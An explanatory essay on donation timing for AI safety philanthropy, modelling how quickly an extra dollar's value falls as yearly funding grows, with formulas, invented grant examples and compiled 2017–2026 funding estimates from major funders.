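# Estimating how fast the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety funding declines

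## What the decline rate is and why donors need it

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Philanthropists fund much of it, and their giving is growing fast. Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so each additional dollar does slightly less good than the one before. The field's **marginal cost-effectiveness** is the good done by one extra dollar at the current level of funding. The **annual decline rate** is the percentage by which this falls from one year to the next. Donors need an estimate of it to decide when to give.

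A donor with $1 million can give it to AI safety work now, or invest it for a year and then give the proceeds. Her choice depends mainly on three numbers. The investment return determines how many dollars she will have. The **hazard rate** is the yearly probability that transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives and ends the period in which present kinds of spending help, so it determines how likely she is to have any use for the money. The decline rate determines how much good each dollar will do. For illustration, if her investment gains 50%, the hazard rate is 10% and a dollar does half as much good next year, waiting achieves 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 of what giving now would achieve. If a dollar does only a fifth less good next year, the product is 1.08 and waiting is slightly better.

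Informed people disagree widely about the return and the hazard rate. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) works out how fast to spend his own charitable savings, generally assuming a return of 5% a year after inflation. A reader answered that 50–100% a year would be reasonable for funds that bet on AI, given their recent record. Dickens replied that a few very good years are, if anything, weak evidence of poor ones to come. He also assumes that his money stops mattering once the singularity arrives. William MacAskill rejects that assumption in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode from July 2026. He argues that philanthropists should do most of their spending while AI is rapidly accelerating its own progress, and should not treat the arrival of such AI as a deadline. Two donors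 who expect transformative AI in the same year may therefore use very different hazard rates.

Waiting also gives donors time to learn, which can lower the return they need to justify waiting. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay addressed to shareholders in AI companies, illustrated this with admittedly invented figures. In the example, the chance of finding a better cause within the year cut the return needed from 70% to 40%.

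### The marginal dollar and the average dollar

A short list of invented grants illustrates the decline. The units of good are arbitrary, and funders can pay for part of a grant.

| Invented grant | Cost | Good per $1 million | Running total of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. More years for a proven research team | $20 million | 100 | $20 million |
| B. Independent tests of new AI models | $30 million | 60 | $50 million |
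| C. Fellowships in AI policy | $20 million | 40 | $70 million |
| D. Retraining for mid-career engineers | $30 million | 20 | $100 million |
| E. Travel, translation and conferences | $80 million | 10 | $180 million |

If funders have $80 million this year, they pay for A, B and C in full and for the first $10 million of D. Together these do 4,800 units of good, an average of 60 per $1 million. But the donor's $1 million goes to D, where it does 20 units of good. If she judged her gift by the field's average, she would overestimate its effect threefold.

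Suppose the same list comes up again next year and funders have $160 million. They now finish D and spend $60 million on E. An extra $1 million does 10 units of good, half what it did before, while the average falls by only about 40%, from 60 to 36. In this example, anyone who estimated the decline from averages would put it too low. (The halving is an artefact of invented numbers and no evidence about the real rate.)

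Real grantmakers do something similar. In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described how one of the fund's managers ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. The fund wanted to correct donors' common mistake of assuming that their gift pays for a charity's average work, or even its best.

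The **funding bar** is the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a grantmaker will still make a grant. On the invented list, it is 20 in the first year and 10 in the second. Applications arrive all year, so a real grantmaker has to set the bar by guessing its future income and applications. The bar can also rise, as it did at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, when donations were unusually low and applications unusually good. A grantmaker with a large budget still has a bar. Coefficient Giving describes a steep increase in its grants in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) but still expects to refuse many good proposals.

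A funder with a large fortune faces the $1 million donor's choice every year. It compares today's grants with its **last dollar**, the least valuable dollar it expects to spend. Suppose a funder that supplies most of the field's money expects next year's giving to extend to E. A dollar it saves today will go to E and do half as much good as a dollar spent on D, so the funder should save it only if its investments will more than double.

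Estimating the value of the last dollar is much harder than defining it. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to do so in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. A year earlier, his organisation had assumed that its last dollar would do about as much good as cash given to very poor people. By December 2016 he thought this too pessimistic. He imagined four ways in which his staff might one day find billions of dollars' worth of grants five times as good as the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. One was a large need for money in some outstanding cause, such as risks from advanced AI. He gave each a 10% chance, which makes the chance of at least one 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Even if the last dollar achieved nothing in all other cases, it would then do 0.34 × 5, or 1.7, times as much good on average as a dollar given to the top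 charities. Karnofsky meant the 10% figures only as a rough way of thinking. He said he had very low confidence in the result and that it was of little use for judging particular grants.

Donors who cannot see anyone's list often use **neglectedness** instead, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. On a neglected problem, the money runs out near the top of the list. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), a blog post by an individual donor, applies the idea to timing. The donor imagines that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he has $200,000 to give, either all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year, so he leans towards giving it all now.

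The percentages measure crowding, though, and measure value only if each 1% rise in funding does the same amount of good. Neglectedness can also mislead when a list is short. If the invented list ended after A, a field with $20 million would look badly neglected even though an extra dollar would do nothing.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest AI safety grantmaker. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away across all causes, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures. In a piece published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna wrote that money from other donors came to over $200 million in 2025, and that she and Moskovitz were nearing a "spend-down rate",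 the pace at which a fortune eventually runs out. A funder in that position has a practical reason to know how much good its last dollar does.

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller by comparison. It specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, reports more than 820 of these since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its managers closed it in August 2026. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders had by then set up similar programmes and that the managers saw more valuable uses for their own time. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has new staff and no track record yet. The old fund is still useful for estimating the decline rate because it publicly described its marginal grants.

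The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses a procedure called the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects by priority and each funder decides how much to trust each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

The fourth group has given little so far compared with what it may give. Many employees and early backers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, intend to donate much of the value of their shares and have pledged billions of dollars. They cannot easily sell the shares until the company lists on a stock exchange. Smith reported in September 2026 that a listing was likely before the end of the year.

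These donors complicate the $1 million donor's calculation, because their wealth may rise along with her investments. Carol N (2026) argues for early giving on this basis in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, using a simple model in which a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all philanthropic funding. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's total. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other AI shareholders are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. Her share will then be 1%, so in this model waiting reduces her impact by 98%.

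According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N recommends 30–50%. MacAskill expects returns of perhaps ten to a hundred times the original investment, though the Forethought episode does list crowding out by new money as a reason not to wait. It also treats the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors, a group that surely includes ours. Carol N's model is more explicit about what a later dollar will buy, but it relies on a projected $100 billion and an untested rule of proportional impact. If growth in funding reduced the impact of each dollar less steeply than that rule assumes, a donor who waited would lose far less impact.

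### Why nobody can observe the rate

AI safety has no agreed unit of output, while global health has workable ones. Coefficient Giving converts gains in health and income into a common measure of value, divides by the cost of the grant and compares the result with a minimum. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that the funder lowered this minimum in 2026 from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, so anyone could see that it had halved. In AI safety one can count papers, trained researchers or new laws, but there is no accepted way to convert one into another. Many donors care about the probability of catastrophe, and some measure reductions in it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Nobody can measure such a change directly, and nobody can compare the world with a grant to the same world without it.

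Results also arrive late and unevenly. A stipend that moves a physics student into safety research may take five years to produce anything. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. This makes a decline very hard to detect, even for someone who could recognise a success immediately. Suppose a fund makes a hundred marginal grants a year, each with a one in a hundred chance of success. It has a 37% chance of seeing no successes in a given year. If each grant's chance of success then falls to one in two hundred, marginal cost-effectiveness halves, and the fund can expect one success every two years instead of one a year. It would take many years to distinguish that change from luck.

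Grantmakers' own scores would help, but few publish them, and the known ones were not designed to track explicit cost-effectiveness. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, which had risen from 2.5 to 2.9 by August 2023. They focused mostly on whether a grant would clear the threshold, so they took less care over scores far above or below it. The rise therefore shows that the fund had become more selective, but not by what percentage its bar for cost-effectiveness increased.

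Donors also have little independent evidence about grantmakers. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the organisation, which assesses grantmakers for donors, approached eight potential evaluators of work on global catastrophic risks. Only one was available and ready for assessment, and it funds nuclear weapons policy. This need not mean that grantmakers are hiding anything, since new funds need time to build a record.

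Estimates of the decline rate have to come from indirect evidence. Yearly funding totals are the nearest thing to hard data, and a formula can convert their growth into a decline rate, given an assumption about how steeply returns diminish. Changes in large funders' bars for making grants are also evidence, though a bar also moves when a funder's assets rise or fall. Descriptions of the grants a fund would make at different budgets help too, but they depend on their writers' judgement. The rest is informed opinion, which often indicates the direction of a change but not its size. For instance, Coefficient Giving holds that resources are worth more to its grantees today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan, but it doesn't estimate how much more.

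## A formula that links funding growth to the decline rate

Suppose that marginal cost-effectiveness, m, depends on only two things: how much funders spend in a year, F, and the quality of the opportunities available to them, A. A simple way to combine these is

m = A × F^(−η)

The exponent η (eta) is the **slope**, the percentage by which m falls for each 1% rise in funding, for small changes. With a slope of 0.5, 1% more funding makes an extra dollar about 0.5% less valuable. With a slope of 0, more funding doesn't change the value of an extra dollar. A has no natural unit, but the decline rate depends only on how A changes from one year to the next.

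In 2021 Open Philanthropy applied this formula to the charities that GiveWell recommends, with a slope of 0.375. At that slope, doubling the expected funding would make an extra dollar 23% less valuable, since 2^(−0.375) is about 0.77.

### From one year to the next

Dividing next year's m by this year's leaves two ratios. F₁/F₀ is the **funding growth**, the factor by which yearly funding rises. A₁/A₀ is 1 plus the **opportunity growth**, the yearly change in what a dollar could achieve if the level of funding stayed the same. So

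m₁/m₀ = (funding growth)^(−η) × (1 + opportunity growth)

and the annual decline rate is 1 minus this number.

In a hypothetical field, yearly funding rises from $100 million to $150 million, the slope is 0.8 and opportunities improve by 10%. Since 1.5^(−0.8) is about 0.72, the new money alone would make an extra dollar 28% less valuable. The better opportunities offset some of this, raising the multiplier to 0.72 × 1.1, or about 0.80, so the decline rate is 20%. Opportunities would have to improve by 38% to prevent any decline.

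The slope of 0.8 describes small changes, so multiplying it by the 50% rise in funding to get a 40% fall overstates the decline. A 50% rise amounts to about 41 successive rises of 1%, and each lowers marginal cost-effectiveness by 0.8% of its current value, which shrinks at each step.

A rises when grantmakers find more good projects than before. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of opportunities at least eight times as good as cash transfers to the very poor, but GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million. With a slope of 0.375, this makes A at least (600/430)^0.375, or 1.13, times what they had expected, so a dollar would do at least 13% more good at any given level of funding. Nobody counts AI safety opportunities in this way.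 If marginal cost-effectiveness there fell by 20% in a year, we could not tell from the fall alone whether the slope was steep or the opportunities had got worse.

F needs a consistent definition too. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, warns that narrow measures of a new field's inputs can grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A slope that describes one grantmaker's budget may therefore not suit growth figures for the whole field. The survey also notes that doubling research spending may not double the research, since the extra money can push up prices. An economist might want to remove this effect, but a donor should leave it in the slope, because higher salaries mean that her dollars buy less work.

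### Where a constant slope could come from

The invented list of grants in the previous section does not have a constant slope. When funding rises from $60 million to $80 million, an extra dollar goes to D instead of C and does half as much good, which implies a slope of 2.4. A further rise to $160 million halves an extra dollar's value again, which implies a slope of 1. Between $80 million and $90 million, an extra dollar's value does not change. A longer list of smaller grants would smooth out these steps, but the slope could still vary.

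The slope is constant if the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few opportunities are far better than the rest and many are mediocre. The derivation has four steps.

1. Let E(x) be the amount of money that funders could spend in a year on opportunities with a cost-effectiveness of at least x. Under a Pareto distribution, E(x) = K × x^(−α). K is the overall supply of opportunities, and α, the tail index, determines how quickly the supply grows as standards fall.
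2. Suppose that funders start with the best opportunity and work down. Once they have spent F, they have paid for everything better than some level m and nothing worse, so F = K × m^(−α).
3. Solving for m gives m = K^(1/α) × F^(−1/α).
4. This is the original formula, with A = K^(1/α) and η = 1/α.

| Tail index α | Money that funders could spend if they halved the bar | Slope η | Fall in m when funding doubles |
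|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 0.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times as much | 0.33 | 21% |

New money lowers marginal cost-effectiveness slowly if funders could find many more opportunities to fund by lowering their standards a little. The third step also shows that m stays the same if K and F grow by the same factor, so avoiding a decline requires the supply of opportunities at every level of quality to grow as fast as funding.

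The result depends heavily on funders taking the best opportunities first. If they chose at random, an extra dollar would always do an average amount of good, and m would not fall until the list ran out. Real funders are somewhere between these two cases. They rank projects by expected results, so the Pareto distribution has to describe their expectations. If they can barely distinguish a brilliant proposal from a mediocre one, they will give both similar scores, and m will fall slowly. The derivation also treats opportunities as independent, although a grant to a training programme may well make a research group's next hire easier.

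The formula also cannot hold all the way down to zero funding. With a slope of 1 or more, it implies that the first few dollars did infinite good. It is safer to apply the formula only to changes around the present funding level.

A field that mixes different kinds of work may not have a constant slope. Berger and Favaloro give the example of two hypothetical malaria charities. One distributes bednets, and its cost-effectiveness falls only from 1,100 times their benchmark for the first $10 million to 1,000 times for the second. The other researches new treatments and falls from 2,000 times to 500, because there are too few specialists to hire. As the bar for funding falls, the scalable work receives a growing share of the money and the overall slope flattens. Open Philanthropy expected this in its own giving, with a larger share going to GiveWell's charities as its resources grew. AI safety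 has no obvious equivalent of bednets, so its slope may flatten less. Berger and Favaloro describe their own modelling with a constant slope as very rough and driven by assumptions.

### Logarithmic returns

When α is 1, η is also 1, and doubling the funding halves the value of an extra dollar. The total good done then rises with the logarithm of funding, so every doubling adds the same amount. Many people assume these **logarithmic returns** by default when they know little about a field.

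Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. He imagined a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with how much good solving them would do. About as many problems might then cost $1–10 million to solve as $10–100 million. Solving all the expensive ones would do about as much good as solving all the cheap ones, but cost about ten times as much.

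In one of his examples, a hundred equally valuable problems are each 5% harder than the last. Solving every problem up to a certain difficulty costs roughly 21 times as much as solving the hardest of them. Funders who accept half the cost-effectiveness can therefore spend about twice as much. This is the Pareto case with α = 1.

Cotton-Barratt also worked out what happens if nobody knows which problems are easy and people work on all of them at once. With a hundred problems, marginal value then falls by a factor of only 1.4 when total resources rise from 1,000 units to 2,000, a slope of about 0.5. With two hundred problems, the factor is 1.9 and the slope about 0.9. He was sceptical of this slower decline, which arises because effort concentrates on the shrinking number of unsolved problems, while real fields tend to discover new questions as they grow.

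AI safety might be more like a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* deals with this case. Suppose that solving the problem could take anything from $100 million to $100 billion, and that the solution is equally likely to come in each doubling of total spending. There are about ten doublings in this range, so each has about a 10% chance of success. But each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so the chance of success per dollar halves each time.

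When funding doubles without solving the problem, each remaining doubling becomes more likely to solve it. If $1 billion has not solved the problem, the next dollar has a 1 in 4.6 billion chance of solving it. If $2 billion has not solved it either, the chance is 1 in 7.8 billion, a fall of only 41%. A donor planning ahead should still assume a 50% fall, because there is a 15% chance that the second billion will solve the problem, in which case her later dollar would add nothing.

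This argument assumes that people don't know how much money a solution requires. If they know that it requires at least $1 billion of routine work, the early money has no chance of completing it, and returns rise sharply once total funding passes that amount.

Cotton-Barratt compared his theory with some historical evidence. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. American drug approvals show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt accepted that it may have other causes. He also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. The first number grew with the logarithm of the second in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones,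 which corresponds to a slope of 0.5. AI safety is a young field, so this is some reason to expect a slope below 1, although counting eminent people is a doubtful way to measure progress.

Open Philanthropy initially assumed that research and advocacy have roughly logarithmic returns, because they depend on scarce people. It made this assumption about other causes, but most AI safety spending also goes to research and advocacy. The malaria researchers in Berger and Favaloro's example would face an even steeper decline. However, returns usually decline more slowly across a field than within any one organisation, since funders can give to another organisation when the first runs out of people to hire.

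In a very small field, the slope may be negative, so that each dollar makes the next one more valuable. A lone researcher has nobody to check her work, and students will hesitate to enter a field with no jobs. Brian Tomasik makes the related point that start-up charities with few funders need a certain amount of money to get going. Donors rarely know where such a threshold lies, and averaging over the possibilities can turn a sudden jump in returns into a gradual decline. AI safety as a whole has probably outgrown this stage, but a new branch of it may not have.

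### This year's spending and all spending so far

Cotton-Barratt's argument is based on all the resources a field has ever received, since a solved problem stays solved. The formula above uses only this year's funding. Both can matter, because spending a lot in one year uses up things that renew, such as qualified applicants, mentors and grantmakers' time, while spending over many years uses up things like easy research questions, which aren't replaced.

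Economists separate these effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to T^(−β) × I^λ, where T is the level of technology and I is current research effort. If λ is below 1, people who work at the same time get in each other's way. If β is above 0, progress becomes harder as ideas accumulate. An extra unit of current effort has a value proportional to I^(λ−1), so the slope for current effort is 1 − λ.

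λ and β are hard to estimate even with decades of data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an estimate of β = 3.1 for the whole economy if λ is 1, but uses β = 2.4 with λ = ¾. With research effort growing by 4% a year, both pairs predict steady technological growth of about 1.3% a year. The growth rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the slope for current effort is 0 or 0.25. Both pairs also imply that ideas become much harder to find as they accumulate. The meta-analyses that Erdil and colleagues cite instead suggest fairly strong diminishing returns to current effort and weak ones to accumulated ideas. AI safety has a much shorter history and no agreed measure of output, so data from the field are unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

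The choice makes a large difference to the decline rate. Suppose that yearly funding is constant and opportunities do not otherwise change. If only this year's spending matters, funding growth is 1 and there is no decline. If all spending so far matters, the total after n years is n times the yearly amount, and m changes by a factor of (n/(n+1))^η the year after, so it keeps falling but by a smaller percentage each year. Under logarithmic returns, m falls by 50% between the first and second years, by 9% between the tenth and eleventh, and by 5% between the twentieth and twenty-first.

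The next table gives more cases with logarithmic returns. In the first three, a hypothetical field has received $100 million a year for ten years.

| Funding | Decline if only this year's spending matters | Decline if all spending so far matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $100 million in year 11 | 0% | 9% |
| Jumps to $200 million in year 11 | 50% | 17% |
| Stays at $200 million in year 12 | 0% | 14% |
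| Has doubled every year for a long time | 50% | 50% |

When funding has grown at a constant rate for a long time, the running total grows at that rate too, so the formula gives the same decline rate with either measure. When funding suddenly accelerates, the total's growth rate takes years to catch up. During those years, a donor who looks only at yearly funding will overestimate how fast cost-effectiveness is declining if the decline comes from running out of easy research questions. The formula with yearly F is easier to apply because people measure yearly funding, and A can fall over time to account for the gradual loss of easy questions.

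A more radical view counts future spending as well. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled the marginal chance of solving AI safety as proportional to 1/x, where x is the total spent on the problem by the time people need a solution. If that date is certain, a dollar given this year and a dollar given next year both add to the same total, so crowding is no reason to give sooner. *Despite billions of extra funding*, an essay for small donors, similarly concludes that in causes concerned with the long-term future, a dollar becomes less valuable only when funding exceeds what people already expected.

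But nobody knows when we will need solutions to AI safety. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive when total spending reaches $1 billion or when it reaches $10 billion. If a dollar is worth 1 unit in the early case, it is worth 0.1 in the late case. A dollar spent now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. A dollar spent after the early date helps only in the late case, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Waiting therefore loses 91% of the expected value, although the chance of missing the deadline is only 50%.

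Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to argue for work on early scenarios. He asked colleagues how the chance of AI within twenty years compared with the chance of AI in the fifty years after that, how relevant present work was to each case, and how much work each would eventually receive. Their median answers implied that extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one. The answers were guesses from five to eight people, whose estimates of how much work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much as the early case.

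Cotton-Barratt also considered whether work attracts more work. If a gift that enlarges the field's total by 1% today keeps it 1% larger permanently, the best time to give is while the total is small. A donor who waits until the total has doubled will enlarge it by half the percentage with the same gift, and under logarithmic returns she will do half as much good. In this model, growth in accumulated spending lowers the value of waiting even if the deadline is certain. He thought the truth probably lay between this model and the one in which present work has no effect on later work.

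### Other people's money and the donor's own

F includes the donor's own gift, but this hardly matters for the donor with $1 million. In a field that receives $100 million a year, her gift raises F by 1%, so under logarithmic returns her last dollar does about 1% less good than her first. If everyone else doubles their giving, all her dollars do about half as much good. She can therefore treat the decline rate as set by other people's giving.

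*Despite billions of extra funding* explains why a small donor can expect about the same marginal cost-effectiveness as a large funder. If she gives $1,000 to an organisation that the funder also supports, the organisation may have $1,000 more to spend, or the funder may reduce its next grant by $1,000 and spend the money on another project near its funding bar. She may do better if she knows of a promising person whom large funders have never met. In that case, she can infer little about the value of her gift from the field's total funding.

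A donor who is small compared with the field may still be large compared with a particular charity, as the blogger in the previous section was. He could avoid some of the fall in value that his own gift would cause by splitting it among several charities.

A large funder has a different problem, because its own plans cause much of the decline. Suppose it gives $50 million of the field's $100 million this year and plans to give $100 million next year, while other donors' giving stays the same. The total will rise to $150 million and, under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar will do a third less good than it does now. The funder could avoid this decline by giving $75 million in each year. It should treat only other donors' giving as fixed when choosing its own, because a forecast of the field's total that includes its planned spending would be misleading. Open Philanthropy's stated aim was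 to make its marginal dollar do equal good in every year, after adjusting for investment returns.

Some donors are small individually but become rich at the same time. *Against much financial risk tolerance* discusses the argument that philanthropists who supply a small proportion of a cause's funding should be more willing to make investments with a lot of idiosyncratic risk, such as start-ups. If one donor's start-up succeeds, she has more to give, but the other donors' budgets don't change. An Anthropic employee's shares don't have this advantage, because her colleagues' wealth rises along with hers.

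## Measuring how fast funding grows

The formula requires the factor by which yearly funding rises. AI safety funding has no official total, and the people who add up grants use different definitions of the field. Much of the apparent growth from one published total to the next comes from these differences.

### The yearly totals

In the 2010s the field was so small that one gift could exceed a year's spending. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counted about $40 million from effective altruism donors for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, revised in January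 2025, collects these estimates and adds later figures from the main funds' grant records.

For 2023 it gives $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or $80 million in all. It counts only work on dangers from advanced AI, not subjects such as fairness, privacy and jobs. A table in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives 2024 figures of $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million for the same three funds, or $81 million in all. By this count, funding hardly grew in 2024, soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large funder, went bankrupt in 2022.

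Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). That is more than twice the combined total in the comments. On the same definition, it committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 for people who seek or give grants, covers more funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes second on its list with $60 million in 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information, and some money appears twice because funders on the list give to one another.

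In mid-2026, someone who works on philanthropic strategy for AI safety informally estimated 2026 donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, of which $1.2 billion comes from Coefficient Giving. The estimate uses a "slightly picky" definition of what counts.

| Year | Total | Who counted | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | All AI safety spending |
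| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Giving by effective altruist donors |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord | Spending to reduce AI risk |
| 2023 | $80 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Three main funds |
| 2024 | $81 million | A comment on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | The same three funds |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments |
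| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments |
| 2025 | $540 million | Sum of figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | Six funders, with Coefficient Giving at $400 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | Its own expected commitments |
| 2026 | $1.5–1.8 billion | Sum of figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | Eight funders, or nine with the OpenAI Foundation |
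| 2026 | $1.6 billion | Informal estimate | Donations to nonprofits |

Most of the almost sevenfold increase from the 2024 total ($81 million) to the 2025 total ($540 million) comes from a change of definition. Coefficient Giving accounts for $63.6 million of the first total and $400 million of the second, but by its own consistent count its giving roughly doubled.

### Growth from one year to the next

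The best evidence for growth comes from funders with comparable figures for two successive years. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by a factor of 2.1. Longview more than doubled the money it directed, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI funding also seems to have roughly doubled. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations in the fund's 2025 round from their websites and finds that about 86% of $34 million went to AI. That is $29 million, or 2.2 times the previous year's $13.2 million, though a different person did the sorting each year. Philanthropic funding probably doubled in 2025.

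Growth in 2026 looks faster but is less certain, because the figures are still partly forecasts. Coefficient Giving's commitments will rise by a factor of at least 2.8 if it reaches $1 billion. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million, over three times as much as before, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million, about the same as before. The bulletin's figure for Longview, $350 million, comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. Based on the bulletin's figures, the total would grow by a factor of 3.3, or 2.8 without the OpenAI Foundation. If Longview moved nothing more after June, growth without the OpenAI Foundation would fall to a factor of 2.5.

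Even a funder's forecasts of its own giving may be unreliable. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, since helping to start new organisations takes more staff time than enlarging existing grants. Within months, its AI giving was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

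The informal estimate of $1.6 billion for 2026 includes a growth factor of only 1.6 a year. If funding grew at that rate from 2025 to 2026, it was about $1 billion in 2025, nearly twice what the bulletin's funders gave. The estimator may have meant an average over a longer period. Funding grew by an average factor of 1.8 a year from $9 million in 2017 to $1.6 billion in 2026, or 1.7 a year if measured from 2019. The estimator also expected the rate to rise, partly because technical safety work has been growing faster than the rest and is becoming a larger part of the total. A factor of 1.6 therefore describes long-run growth reasonably well but fits 2025 and 2026 poorly.

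According to an estimate from the spring of 2026, AI safety nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year. The later figure of $1.6 billion is an estimate of what donors would give over the whole year, so the difference between the two doesn't show that funding grew by 60% in a few months. The spring estimate also included a forecast of about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell their shares, which would mean doubling in roughly a year. The two estimates may well have the same author, so they should not count as independent evidence.

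An error in the growth factor can lead philanthropists to set aside billions of dollars too much or too little. The mid-2026 estimator calculated that they would need $6.7 billion today to fund AI safety nonprofits indefinitely, if costs start at $1.5 billion a year and grow by a factor of 1.6 each year while investments double. If costs grew by a factor of 1.8, they would need about $14 billion, and if costs also doubled every year, no finite sum would be enough.

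### How the definition changes the rate

Coefficient Giving's growth in a single year depends on how much of its work one counts. The figures for all causes and for technical safety come from its letter, and those in the middle row come from its later account.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to all causes | | Over $1 billion | More than 1.5 |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 |
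| Technical AI safety only | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 |

If returns are logarithmic, the growth in the middle row would mean that an extra dollar is about half as valuable, and the growth in the bottom row would mean that it is about 70% less valuable. Neither measure is wrong, but a donor who will only ever support technical research has some reason to prefer the narrower one. However, technical funding grew so fast partly because the funder believed that the opportunities had improved, so the narrower measure will exaggerate the decline unless she also allows for that. The broader measure is better for a donor who is willing to move between research, policy and training, as large grantmakers do.

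Public grant databases can also distort estimates of growth. Open Philanthropy explained in its review of 2024 that its database generally omits money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of its funds that year and roughly 20% in 2025, so a series taken from the database would show slower growth than the funder's full accounts. Open Philanthropy also reported technical AI safety commitments of "roughly $50 million" in the 2024 review, but later gave the figure as $46 million.

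#### Commitments and spending

Large grants often cover several years, but a count of commitments puts all of the money in the year of the decision. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. In 2021, a five-year grant of $11 million to a research centre in Berkeley made that year's total look unusual.

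Suppose grantees spend half of every grant in the year they receive it and half in the next. Coefficient Giving's commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 then produce spending of about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. Spending grows by a factor of 2.6 between those two years, while commitments grow by a factor of 2.8. If the funder commits $1 billion again in 2027, commitments do not grow, but spending still rises by 48%.

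The best measure for a donor depends on what makes her dollar less valuable. A commitment immediately removes a good proposal from the list and takes up grantmakers' time. Competition for researchers and mentors increases later, when the grantee hires. For a donor choosing among proposals this year, commitments are probably the better guide, though averaging them over two or three years keeps one very large grant from dominating the estimate.

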